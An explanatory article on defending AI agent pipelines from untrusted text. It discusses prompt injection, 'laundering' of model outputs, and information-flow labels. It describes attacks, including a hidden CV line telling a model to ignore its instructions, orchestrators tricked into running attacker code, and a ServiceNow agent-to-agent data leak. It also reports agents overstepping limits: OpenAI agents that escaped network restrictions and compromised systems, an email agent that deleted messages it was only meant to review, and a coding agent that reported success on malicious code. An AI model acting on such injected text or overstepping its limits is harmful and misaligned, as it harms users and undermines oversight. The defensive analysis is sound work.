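# How to keep untrusted model outputs from driving decisions in AI agent pipelines

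## Agent pipelines and where their text comes from

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for someone. The model alone produces only text, so the agent connects it to tools, which are ordinary software that can read a mailbox, search the web, run code or transfer money. In an agent pipeline, several models, tools and stores of saved text pass results to one another, and a component at the end acts on what it receives.

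Much of the text in a pipeline comes from people who have no authority over what the pipeline should do, such as people who write web pages or send emails. Their text may be good information, but it becomes a problem when it causes a consequential action, meaning a tool call with effects that matter outside the pipeline, such as paying, sending, deleting or publishing.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most agents follow the same steps:

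1. The user makes a request. The agent program puts it into a prompt, together with the developer's standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. The program converts the prompt into tokens (numbers that stand for short pieces of text) and sends them to the model, which produces new tokens in reply.
3. The reply is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example to run a command or open a file.
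4. If the model asked for a tool call, the program runs the tool and appends the result to the conversation.
5. The program sends the lengthened conversation back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model gives an answer and asks for no more tools.

The model can only request a tool call, which the surrounding program then executes or refuses, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. That program can therefore apply a firm check on what the agent does, outside the model.

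Tool results also stay in the conversation. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the model receives the accumulated text again at each one. A web page the agent opened early on is still in the model's input when it writes an email much later.

### Roles in a multi-model system

The planner is the model that chooses which tools to call. In larger systems, it delegates some work to sub-agents, each of which runs its own loop. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, recommends them for side tasks that would fill the main conversation with search results and logs. The sub-agent reads these in a separate context and returns a summary. Developers can limit a sub-agent's tools and assign it a cheaper model. They can also set one up as a reviewer, which examines another component's work.

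A summariser shortens text that has grown too long. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process in one call. When a Codex conversation passes a set threshold, the program replaces it with a smaller list of items. In an early version, the model wrote an ordinary summary that became the new input. In the current version, the list includes an encrypted item instead of the summary, so a developer cannot read it to learn which web page shaped it.

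Memory keeps text outside the context window for later use. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, describes an Anthropic research system whose lead agent saves its plan to memory at the start, because the system truncates a context of more than 200,000 tokens. Other memories last from one session to the next.

A handoff is the text or data that one component passes to the next. Handoffs usually omit a great deal by design. Anthropic states that a Claude sub-agent returns only its final message to its parent. The parent does not have to process the dozens of files the sub-agent read, but it also cannot directly see whose words the report is based on.

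### One stream of tokens

Agent programs mark where text came from by giving each message a role: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the person's request, "assistant" for the model's own output and "tool" for tool results. Developers train models to give the system and user roles more weight than tool results. But before each call, the program joins all the messages into one string, in which the role markers are just more tokens.

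Older systems had a similar weakness. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that the telephone network once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling the right tone. Moving the signals to a separate channel fixed this. Databases had the same problem when attackers typed commands into web forms, and programmers solved it by fixing the structure of each query before adding user input. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, explain that the database solution does not carry over to language models because English has no grammar that lets software tell a command from a value, as a database language does. A model also learns in training to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security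 Centre makes a similar point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, writing that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much role markers help. They trained classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which role marker enclosed a passage. They used identical passages under every marker so that the classifiers could learn only the marker's effect. When text written in the style of one role was placed under another role's marker, the classifiers mostly classified it as the role it imitated. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this measured confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

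Attackers exploit this with indirect prompt injection. They plant instructions in content that an agent will read, whereas in direct injection they type the instructions to the model as its user. David C gives an example of indirect injection in a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may follow these instructions.

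Recent models resist such attacks much better than older ones, but some attacks still succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against all 13, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the later Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Repeated attempts make success much more likely. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test of Opus 4.5 on coding tasks in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try and 63.0% with a hundred, and an outsider can send a hundred emails almost as easily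 as one. Gray Swan has continued the contest, with rounds up to August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and its scenarios include unintended financial transactions.

### Four reasons to distrust a component's output

The security literature discusses hostile input more than any other reason to distrust a model's output. A sub-agent that reads an attacker's words may pass them on, even if it is a good model from an honest supplier. Narisetty and colleagues therefore count other agents' earlier outputs and anything in stored memory as untrusted, along with web pages and emails.

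A component may also just be weak. Developers send bulk reading to cheap models, which make more mistakes, though strong models make them too. Costa and colleagues note that a model working entirely on trusted data can misread what the user wanted or call a tool needlessly, with consequences much like those of an attack.

Sometimes an outside party runs the component or wrote its code. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 42,447 "skills", add-on packages that extend what an agent can do. The audit found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of them. Most of those vulnerabilities may be careless mistakes, but the paper also describes a campaign that planted more than 1,000 malicious skills in a public registry to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

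Finally, the operator may doubt the model's aims. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses a case in which OpenAI's agents, during internal training and evaluation with some safeguards switched off, used a shared software-package service to communicate between sandboxes and get around network restrictions. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at OpenAI itself. The agents were pursuing their evaluation tasks, with no outside attacker directing them.

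Most published defences address only hostile input. In what Narisetty and colleagues call the standard threat model, only the developer's instructions and the user's request are trusted, and the attacker controls neither the model's weights nor the software that enforces the rules. Costa and colleagues list the language model itself as trusted. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey of defences, describes a design in which the planner receives only the user's instructions and no third-party data. The formal analysis in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (November 2026) still assumes that the adversary cannot control the plan. Qu and colleagues add that most defences also assume that the tools are honest.

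Assuming that hostile text is the only threat makes it possible to prove some guarantees, and the threat is common enough to justify the effort. But keeping hostile text away from a planner doesn't protect against a planner that makes mistakes or has aims of its own. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as untrusted whatever the cause of a bad request, and puts the protection where the request meets the outside world. A rule that forbids payments to unknown accounts will stop such a payment whether it was caused by an attacker, a misreading or a misaligned model. It is difficult to write rules that capture what the user wanted, and the paper lists this as an open research problem.

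### Origin, truth and authority

The origin, truth and authority of a piece of text are easy to confuse. Its origin is the source it came from, as recorded by the channel it arrived on, not as claimed in the text. Its truth is whether it matches the facts. Its authority is the set of actions it may justify.

Suppose someone writes on a public web page that a program on a company's servers has a security hole, and that every reader should delete the program immediately. The writer is right about the hole but has no right to delete anything on those servers. An agent that reads the page may pass the warning on to an administrator, but it should not delete the program because the page tells it to. Now suppose the company's finance manager, who may approve payments, instructs an agent to pay a supplier €9,000 when the contract amount is €900. The manager had the authority to give that order even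 though the figure is wrong.

These problems need different remedies. Checking the contract would catch the manager's error, but fact-checking the web page would not give it authority over the decision. Proving where a message came from solves neither problem. A digital signature can show who sent a message, but, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes, authentication does not establish safety or correctness. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between what influences a decision and what supports it. A false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it.

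David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, a model that reads email from strangers could use only the tools that strangers are allowed to use.

### The invoice pipeline

A hypothetical company uses agents to help pay its bills. One of its suppliers, Brandt Paper, sends invoices by email. A cheap model, the reader, extracts the details of each invoice. A second model, the summariser, condenses them to one line, which goes into a memory. On Fridays an accounts clerk tells the payment agent to pay whatever is due that week. The payment agent looks up the invoices in memory and calls the bank's transfer tool. The payment agent's model is the planner because it chooses the tool calls.

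An attacker breaks into the mailbox of Brandt Paper, a supplier, and takes a genuine invoice, number 2081 for €8,400. The attacker changes only the bank account, from one ending in 3310 to one ending in 7702, and emails the invoice from the supplier's usual address.

| Handoff | From | To | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mailbox | Reader | The whole email, with the sender's address and the altered invoice |
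| 2 | Reader | Summariser | Supplier, invoice number, amount, due date, account number |
| 3 | Summariser | Memory | "Brandt Paper, invoice 2081: €8,400 due Friday, account ending 7702" |
| 4 | Memory | Payment agent | The same line, among the other invoices due |
| 5 | Payment agent | Bank tool | A request to transfer €8,400 to the account ending 7702 |

The only consequential action is the transfer after the fifth handoff, and by then the money is on its way to the attacker. Yet every model did its job. The reader copied the number correctly, the summariser kept it, and the clerk, which is authorised to order payments, ordered this one. The email contained no instruction for a model to obey, so a filter for planted commands would find nothing, and a planner that resisted every prompt injection would still send the money. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns in general terms that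 false data can reach a tool's arguments even when the agent follows no outside instruction.

The account number is false and came from an outside email. The company may use a supplier's email to learn that a bill exists, but the email alone may not determine which account receives the money, even if the number is correct. The amount and due date came from the same email and happen to be true, and all three are stored in memory in one sentence.

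The loss could also happen without a thief, because the reader could misread a digit of a genuine invoice. If an outside firm ran the summariser, that firm could swap the number. The payment agent would receive much the same line in each case. The sender's address was dropped at the second handoff, so the line reads like a finding of the company's own system. The text has been laundered, meaning that it gained trust along the way though nobody checked the number.

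## What it means to launder a model's output

Laundering is any step after which a system treats unchecked text as more trustworthy than its sources justify. Trustworthiness depends on what the text is used for, so a pipeline that used Brandt Paper's email only as evidence that a bill had arrived would not be laundering it.

A check has to be able to fail, and it has to rely on something other than the text itself. The company could compare the account number with the one in its signed contract, or phone the supplier on a number it already had. Shortening a text, storing it or returning it through a tool is not a check, because each works equally well whether the number is true or false. An authorised person may also decide to accept the number for a stated purpose. This is endorsement, which differs from laundering because somebody made the decision and can be held responsible for it.

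*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that rewrite their own memories and skills, distinguishes provenance loss, in which information about the source disappears, from laundering, in which the text then appears to have a stronger role than its origin warrants. If the payment agent treated every line without a source as untrusted, the missing sender's address would cause delays but not theft.

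### Three kinds of laundering

In one kind of laundering, a handoff loses the record of where information came from, as when the reader passes on Brandt Paper's details without the sender's address. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested how a similar omission affects a model that approves or refuses actions. Hu wrote 40 requests that would be fine with permission and risky without it, such as giving a contractor access to a company's analytics dashboard. One version of the note accompanying each request attributed the claim of authorisation to a planning agent and marked it as unverified. The other stated only that the action was authorised. Removing the caveat raised approval from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 48% to almost 100% for GPT-4o-mini. Mistral-7B approved everything even with the caveat, so keeping it helps only if the next model acts on it. Naming the source was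 much less effective than marking the claim as unverified. Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the risky requests when the note described the claim as "requester-reported", compared with 16% when it described the claim as unverified.

A system also loses the record of an output's origin when a false record replaces it. *CiteShade* (2026) describes an attack on systems that answer questions from several documents and cite them. A planted document changes the answer, but the model cites a different document that had no influence on the answer.

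In another kind of laundering, a system records a guess as an observation. If a model reading an account number can't make out a smudged digit and picks the most likely one, the system's memory stores the number just as it would if the digit had been clear. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to memories that store everything as plain text, so that what an agent observed looks the same as what it inferred. In the paper's design, a statement counts as a fact only if it is linked to the original words that support it.

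In the remaining kind of laundering, a claim comes to be treated as authority for actions that its source had no right to authorise, even if its wording and accuracy stay the same. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page that tells readers to resume a certain workflow whenever they set up monitoring. A model that writes memories stores this as the user's own workflow, and the agent follows it in a later task as if the user had asked for it. Xu, Xiao and colleagues attribute the harm to this unauthorised gain in authority, so a filter that looks for malicious wording may have nothing left to find.

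Text can gain authority even when its source is known. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes agent programs that copy the text of a tool result, unchanged, into a new model call under the user's role. The model receiving it may then follow the tool's instructions as if they were the user's, even if it ranks users above tools as its developers intended. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) isolates the same problem in memory by keeping a statement fixed and varying only who made it.

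The invoice pipeline combines these failures. Once the sender's address is gone, the number has the authority to direct a payment because it is in the company's memory. If the number was also misread, a guess is now stored as an observation.

### Injection, hallucination and leakage

Laundering often occurs together with better-known failures, but it can occur without any of them.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Needs an attacker? | Needs a false claim? |
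|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A model follows instructions that someone planted in its input | Yes | No |
| Hallucination | A model produces false content | No | Yes |
| Data leakage | Information reaches someone who should not have it | No | No |
| Laundering | Text gains trust or authority that its sources do not justify | No | No |

An agent that reads a command on a web page and immediately obeys it has been hit by an injection, but not necessarily by laundering, because the page's text may still carry the right label at that point. Hu's experiment is the reverse case, since nobody inserted anything and the damage came from what was missing.

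A hallucinated account number isn't laundered as long as the pipeline keeps it marked as a model's unconfirmed guess, but even a correct account number from an unknown sender is laundered once the pipeline uses it to decide where to send money. Fact-checking models more strictly would reduce hallucination, but it wouldn't stop the correct number from being laundered.

Leakage concerns who receives information, while laundering concerns what that information is allowed to influence. They are easy to confuse because a rewrite can remove a secrecy label and a trust label in the same way. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) defines semantic laundering as a rewrite by a model that removes security labels while preserving the meaning, and its example is about secrecy. A sentence about a bug in the confidential "Project Titan" becomes one about a "flagship project" and finally "Improved login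 security", which a filter looking for the project's name would miss. The last version arguably reveals much less than the first, so a lower secrecy label might be right. But a summary of an attacker's claim still comes from an attacker, however vague it is, so vagueness is no reason to raise its trust label.

*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) describes a case in which nobody attacks the system or lies to it. A manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, a record in the company's purchasing software lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". That may accurately describe what the caterer sells, but the model that maintains the agent's memory treats it as a change to the permission. When somebody requests $6,000 of refreshments,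 the agent places the order. The paper also cites a real incident from February 2026, in which an email agent condensed its context, lost its owner's instruction to ask before acting, and deleted more than two hundred messages that it was only supposed to review.

### The risk expert that is another model call

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) is one of the first formal treatments of the problem, and it is theoretical, with no experiments. Romanchuk and Bondar borrow "warrant" from philosophy, where it means whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. They define a statement's warrant as the observations behind it paired with the valid rules of inference that lead from them to the statement. A step adds warrant only if it brings in a new observation or a new valid rule.

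Semantic laundering occurs when a statement with weak warrant crosses a boundary, such as a tool call, and comes out with strong warrant, even though no step along the way added an observation or a valid rule.

The main example is an agent with a tool called "risk expert", described to the agent as assessing the risk of a task. The tool only sends the task to a second language model with a request to assess the risk. When the agent's model calls the tool, the program runs it and appends the second model's reply, such as "High risk", to the conversation as a tool result, in the same form as the result of a database query. The first model then bases its recommendation on this reply, which looks like a finding even though it isn't based on any observation of the world.

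Romanchuk and Bondar locate the error in the program that runs the tools, because it has no way to record what kind of tool produced a result. They propose three classes:

| Class | What the tool does | May its result count as an observation? | Example in the invoice pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Reports the state of something outside the agent | Yes | Fetching an email from the mailbox |
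| Computation | Transforms existing observations by fixed rules | Yes | Adding up the amounts due on Friday |
| Generator | Produces new statements, as a language model does | No | The reader and the summariser |

Developers can easily add the classes when registering tools, and doing so would immediately expose the risk expert. But labelling generators and excluding their results from the observations does not seem to prevent all semantic laundering, although Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that it does. In the invoice pipeline, the payment agent gets its line about invoice 2081 from a memory lookup, which is a database query and therefore an observer. The summariser, a generator, wrote that line. Unless the generator's mark is stored with the line, reading it back turns a model's statement into an observation.

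An observation also covers only what the tool can detect. The mailbox tool can detect that an email contains a certain account number, but not who owns the account. If the company replaced the reader and summariser with ordinary software that copied the fields from each invoice by fixed rules, every step would be an observation or a computation, and the €8,400 would still go to the attacker. Xu and colleagues handle this by applying the "trusted tool" label only to the tool's identity. If a trusted tool reads outside data, its output takes on that data's lower trust level. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) applies the same rule to a trusted tool that merely repeats an attacker's text.

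*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* sets origin by the channel alone, because an attacker who controls the content could forge anything inferred from it. Romanchuk and Bondar differ from this mostly in wording. They argue that warrant must come from content and not from the channel, but the "content-based" program they print never examines the content. It looks up the class of the tool that produced the result, which is a more detailed record of the channel.

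### The self-licensing theorem

Romanchuk and Bondar's central claim is a "Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing". It has three premises:

1. The system treats what the agent's model writes and what its tools return as statements of one type, with no distinction by role.
2. The system accepts tool results as observations, whatever kind of tool produced them.
3. The system gives each statement a status, which decides whether the agent may assert it, must qualify it or must refuse to make it. Statements written by language models may influence that status.

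They conclude from these premises that circular justification is inevitable. In the proof, the agent's model produces a statement, p₁, and a tool passes it to a second model, which returns p₂. Under the second premise, p₂ counts as an observation, and under the third, it helps set the status of p₁. But p₂ is the same type of statement as p₁, and they argue that it comes from the same kind of process. The system's statements therefore justify one another without any evidence from the world.

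The premises describe many real agents fairly well. Agent programs mark tool results with their own role, but they use the same role for a database and a risk expert, so this only seems to contradict the first premise. Ye and colleagues also found in experiments that models often classify text by its style despite its marker.

The word "inevitable" is harder to defend. An agent whose only tools are a calculator and a thermometer can satisfy all three premises and never justify anything in a circle. The proof needs the further assumption that some tool contains a language model and that the agent calls that tool about its own claim. Elsewhere in the paper, Romanchuk and Bondar make the more cautious claim that such architectures cannot *eliminate* circular justification. That claim is sound, because the system has no way to rule out circularity and no record that would reveal it afterwards.

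A second gap is the inference from "same type" to "circular". Under the premises, observations are a subset of the system's statements, so a genuine database result also has the same type as p₁. If sharing a type were enough for circularity, checking a claim against a database would be circular. Circularity depends on whether p₂ is based on anything other than p₁ and the tendencies that produced it, which the premises don't specify.

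Often p₂ does depend on something else. The second model may have a search tool, or it may have read a contract that the first model never saw. A sub-agent that reads forty files and returns a paragraph is a generator under the three classes, but its paragraph is based on observations from forty files, and by Romanchuk and Bondar's definition, new observations add warrant. However, the parent agent can't tell from the paragraph alone whether it summarizes the files or is made up. If the sub-agent's program attaches the source passages, the parent can use them as evidence and treat the paragraph as a guide to them.

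Even without new observations, a second opinion can carry some evidence, provided that the two models don't make all the same mistakes. Suppose a first model makes 100 claims, of which 80 are right. A second model approves 90% of the right claims and 30% of the wrong ones. It approves 72 right claims and 6 wrong ones, so an approved claim has a 92% chance of being right, up from 80%. In general,

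odds after approval = odds before × (approval rate for right claims ÷ approval rate for wrong claims).

If the second model shares all of the first one's blind spots, it approves 90% of the wrong claims as well. The ratio is then 1, and approval is no evidence that a claim is correct. Romanchuk and Bondar's theorem fits this extreme case, and real pairs of models fall between the extremes.

This objection has limits in security, though. The 30% in the example describes ordinary mistakes, but an attacker can look for a false claim that fools both models. Repetition can also be mistaken for agreement. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agent memory in which votes can raise an entry's status, does not count repeated content as independent endorsement and requires votes to come from distinct, authenticated identities. Agreement is also evidence only about the question that both models could answer.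 If two readers both extract the account ending in 7702, the company can be fairly sure that the invoice shows that number, but it has learned nothing about whose account it is.

Romanchuk and Bondar's definitions leave no room for partial evidence. They accept inference rules such as mathematical derivations and verified algorithms, but explicitly exclude "stochastic generation." They also rank warrant only by whether one set of observations and rules contains another, so their system cannot express the difference between a claim that is 60% likely and one that is 95% likely. Under these definitions, a model's opinion adds no warrant. But this exclusion is hard to maintain because they count sensors as observers, and sensors have error rates too. A company could measure its invoice reader's error rate in much the same way as a sensor's, by testing it on thousands of invoices with known contents.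 If the reader copies 99.8% of account numbers correctly, its output is evidence about what an invoice contains, though the result holds only for invoices like those in the test.

So the theorem leaves open the possibility that one model can support another's claim. But a system that records model opinions and measurements in the same category still cannot weigh them differently, however good the models become, and this seems to me the more useful point. No level of measured accuracy would give a stranger authority over the company's payments, either.

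### Orchestrators that trusted their sub-agents

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) showed what this kind of misplaced trust can do in working software. They tested three open-source multi-agent frameworks: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. In a typical set-up, an orchestrator model assigned work to agents that could browse the web, read files, and write and run code.

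The researchers distinguish the data that agents exchange from the metadata, such as progress reports and error messages, which the orchestrator uses to decide what to do next. Their attack exploited the metadata. The user asked the system to look at a web page or file whose text the attacker had written to resemble an error report that called for running a program. The agent that opened it passed the text to the orchestrator, which treated it as that agent's own report of a technical obstacle and had the attacker's program run. Triedman and colleagues describe this as "laundering the adversary's requests", so that the requests appear to be the trusted output of a trusted agent. They also call the sub-agent a confused deputy, an older computer security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges.

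In the main web test, the attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs on average, depending on the framework and the type of orchestrator. Individual combinations ranged from 2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash in MetaGPT to 100% for GPT-4o-mini in one AutoGen set-up. Three known prompt-injection templates, tested for comparison, almost never worked. The models' tendency to refuse harmful requests gave little protection. Systems running GPT-4o never opened the same kind of remote access when users directly asked for it, yet the web attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 58% to 90% of runs.

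In several Crew AI experiments, the coding agent recognised that the program was malicious and wrote warnings beside the code, but the warnings did not reach the orchestrator. The agent reported success, and the orchestrator ordered the code to run.

The attack is a form of indirect prompt injection by the usual definition, because the attacker plants text in content that an agent reads, though Triedman and colleagues present it as distinct. The failure of three older templates shows only that those templates were weak. The new element is the target. The attacker never had to get the browsing agent to do anything harmful, since passing on an error report is that agent's job. The models tested date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The paper reports no reply from the frameworks' developers.

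### The ServiceNow case

A similar weakness appeared in a commercial product in 2025. ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to manage support tickets and other internal work, and its Now Assist agents can enlist one another's help. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that three default settings allowed this even when no administrator had deliberately set it up: the default models supported the feature, agents deployed to the same chat channel joined the same team, and each published agent was visible to its teammates.

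Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One read and categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. He then created an ordinary user who could submit tickets but not read anyone else's, and used that account to submit a ticket with instructions hidden in its description.

When the administrator asked the first agent to categorise the ticket, the system followed the instructions and brought in the more powerful agent. That agent copied a confidential ticket into the ordinary user's own ticket, where the user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to send records out by email.

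The prompt injection led to a data leak because the injected request ran with more authority than its author had. By default, the agents used the permissions of the person who started the conversation, in this case the administrator, rather than those of the person who wrote the ticket. The second agent could therefore open the confidential ticket for someone who was not allowed to open it. Under the rule from Willison and Bista's exchange, the agents' privileges would have dropped to those of the ticket's author as soon as they read the description, and the system would have refused to open the confidential ticket.

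ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the settings. Costello agreed that the software was working as configured, telling The Hacker News that "it isn't a bug in the AI" (*ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked*, 2025). AppOmni has a commercial interest in the finding, since it announced a product in November 2025 to detect and block such attacks on ServiceNow's agents (AppOmni, 2025). But ServiceNow's reply confirms the behaviour. Costello recommends that companies split agents into small teams by task and require a person to approve each use of a tool that changes records or sends email.

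## Integrity labels and checks before an action

In information-flow control, the program surrounding the model attaches a label to each piece of data, works out a label for anything made from that data, and checks the labels before it carries out an action. The program keeps these labels separately, so they remain even if a summary of an email leaves out the sender's address. The technique dates from the 1970s, when researchers were trying to stop military computers from leaking secrets. Wang and colleagues place a group of recent agent defences in this tradition.

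### From secrecy to integrity

Ordinary access control controls who may open a file, but not what they do with the contents, so someone with access can copy a secret into a file that everybody can read. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, proposed controlling the flow of information. In this model, every file, variable and user belongs to a security class. A flow relation, A → B, means that information in class A may move into class B. A combining rule gives the class of anything computed from data in A and B.

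The rules must be consistent. If information may move from A to B and from B to C, it must also be allowed to move from A to C, since a program could move it there in two steps anyway. The combined class of A and B must be at least as restricted as each of them. Otherwise, a program could remove the restrictions on a secret number by adding zero to it. But the combined class should be no more restricted than necessary, so if A and B may each flow into C, their combination may too. Classes that meet these conditions form a lattice, an ordering in which any two members have a least upper bound, or join, which is the lowest member at or above both.

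Denning's examples concern secrecy. Biba worked out the corresponding rules for trust in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for the US Air Force. One example is a route-planning routine in a military logistics package. Everyone should be able to run it, but hardly anyone should be able to change it, and a single secrecy level cannot express both requirements. Biba therefore gave programs and files separate integrity levels and reversed the rules:

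| | A program may read | A program may write to |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Its own level or below | Its own level or above |
| Integrity | Its own level or above | Its own level or below |

Under the strict integrity rule, the payment agent could not even read a memory line based on an outside email. Biba also described a milder "low-water mark" rule, which lets a program read anything but lowers its level to that of the least trusted thing it has read:

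new level = min(old level, level of what it read)

Biba proved that under this rule, information can never end up in a file with a higher integrity level than the file it started from, however many programs pass it along. It was also clear in 1977 that a program could lose the right to change files it needed for its work, and that only restarting the program would restore that right. This is an early case of label creep, in which untrusted labels spread until almost every action is blocked.

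Another rule in the MITRE report lets programs keep their integrity level no matter what they read. This is safe only if someone has verified that each program handles bad input correctly. An agent without labels works in much the same way, but nobody has verified that it handles bad input correctly.

### Non-interference

Biba's rules describe a mechanism. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced a definition of the goal, called non-interference. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) explains that one party does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can affect what the second later sees.

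This can be expressed as a test. Run the system on a sequence of actions. Then delete every action by the party that should have no influence, and run it again from the same starting state. The other party must get the same outputs both times:

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α)), a)

Here s₀ is the starting state, α is the sequence of actions, purge(α) is what remains after the deletion, and a is any action the other party uses to inspect the result.

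For the invoice pipeline, the test is whether the company would make exactly the same payments if Brandt Paper's email were deleted. A pipeline that passed would be safe from the attacker, but an email could never prompt it to pay a bill. Haigh and Young developed a modified definition, which Rushby adopts, that lets one party influence another only through an approved intermediary, such as an encryption device. Endorsement could serve as the intermediary in an agent pipeline.

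### Two lattices for trust

The simplest integrity lattice has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U. The symbol ⊑ means "may flow to", so trusted data may go anywhere that untrusted data may go, but not the reverse. The join, written ⊔, works as follows:

T ⊔ T = T  T ⊔ U = U  U ⊔ U = U

A single untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted, which is how taint spreads. Some labelling schemes, such as Biba's and the recent *APPA* (2026) design for agents, put trusted data at the top of the order and take the minimum instead, which has the same effect.

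Costa and colleagues also describe a richer lattice in which a label is the set of everyone who may have written the data, and the join is the union of the sets. If A, B and C could write to one document, and B, C and D to another, then a text that combines the two has the label

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}

The writers in Costa and colleagues' version are users, because they count the models as trusted. But a developer could also add each model to the label of whatever it produces:

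label of output = labels of all inputs ⊔ {the model}

The label would then name every model that contributed to a text. Each tool could have a list of acceptable models, short for the bank tool and long for a calendar. The program would run a call only if every model named in the call's label was on the tool's list.

Using writers as labels would catch a problem that the two-level lattice misses. Suppose the company asks its cheap reader model to find an account number in a signed contract, and the model misreads a digit. The contract is trusted and the loop treats the model as trusted too, so the wrong number gets the label T. With writers as labels, the number would carry {contracts office, reader}, and the bank tool would reject it if the tool's list left out the reader.

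A label that lists the writers doesn't show who wrote which part, though, or whether they agreed. If a second source independently confirms an account number, combining the two adds a name to the label and makes the number harder to use. Joining labels can only lower trust or leave it unchanged, so someone has to raise it with a separate endorsement.

### The taint-tracking loop

Costa and colleagues add labels to the ordinary agent loop. Each label has an integrity part and a confidentiality part. The developer's instructions and the user's request normally start as trusted and public. The program then repeats these steps:

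1. **Label the tool result.** The program can give the whole result one label or label each field separately. An email's timestamp might be trusted while its body is not.
2. **Update the context label.** The program joins the result's label to the label of everything the model has already read: new context label = old context label ⊔ result label.
3. **Label the proposed call.** The model reads the conversation and asks for a tool call. The program gives the current context label to the choice of tool and to every argument, because it cannot tell which parts of the input shaped the reply. (Less cautious methods try to find out.)
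4. **Check the policy.** The program compares these labels with the rule for that tool.
5. **Act or stop.** If the call passes, the program runs the tool. It labels the result, and any data the tool changed, with the join of the call's labels and the labels of all the data the tool read. If the call fails, the program refuses it.

A refusal ends the run in the formal version, but in the experiments the program reported the refusal to the planner, which could then look for another way to finish the task.

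The context label is essentially Biba's low-water mark applied to a conversation. Once lowered, it never rises again during the session, even if the untrusted text had no effect on the model. The model plays no part in the check, so an attacker who fully controls its reply still can't change the label.

### Two policies

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. One, which can be called the trusted-context rule, covers consequential actions. The program may run a consequential call only if the integrity part of the combined label is T:

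ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T

Here ℓ_f is the label on the choice of tool, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels on its arguments. The action is allowed only if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision to act or the details of the action.

The other, the permitted-readers rule, covers data that leaves the agent. The confidentiality part of a label can be a set of people who may read the data. When the program combines data, it keeps only the people who may read all of it, so here the join is an intersection. If S is the set of permitted readers and R is the set of people who would receive the data, the program may send it only if

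R ⊆ S

Microsoft's article *Information-flow control* gives an example in which an agent could leak information without an attacker, by being too helpful. Alex asks the agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who is not allowed to see them yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it cannot send Marco a reply on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

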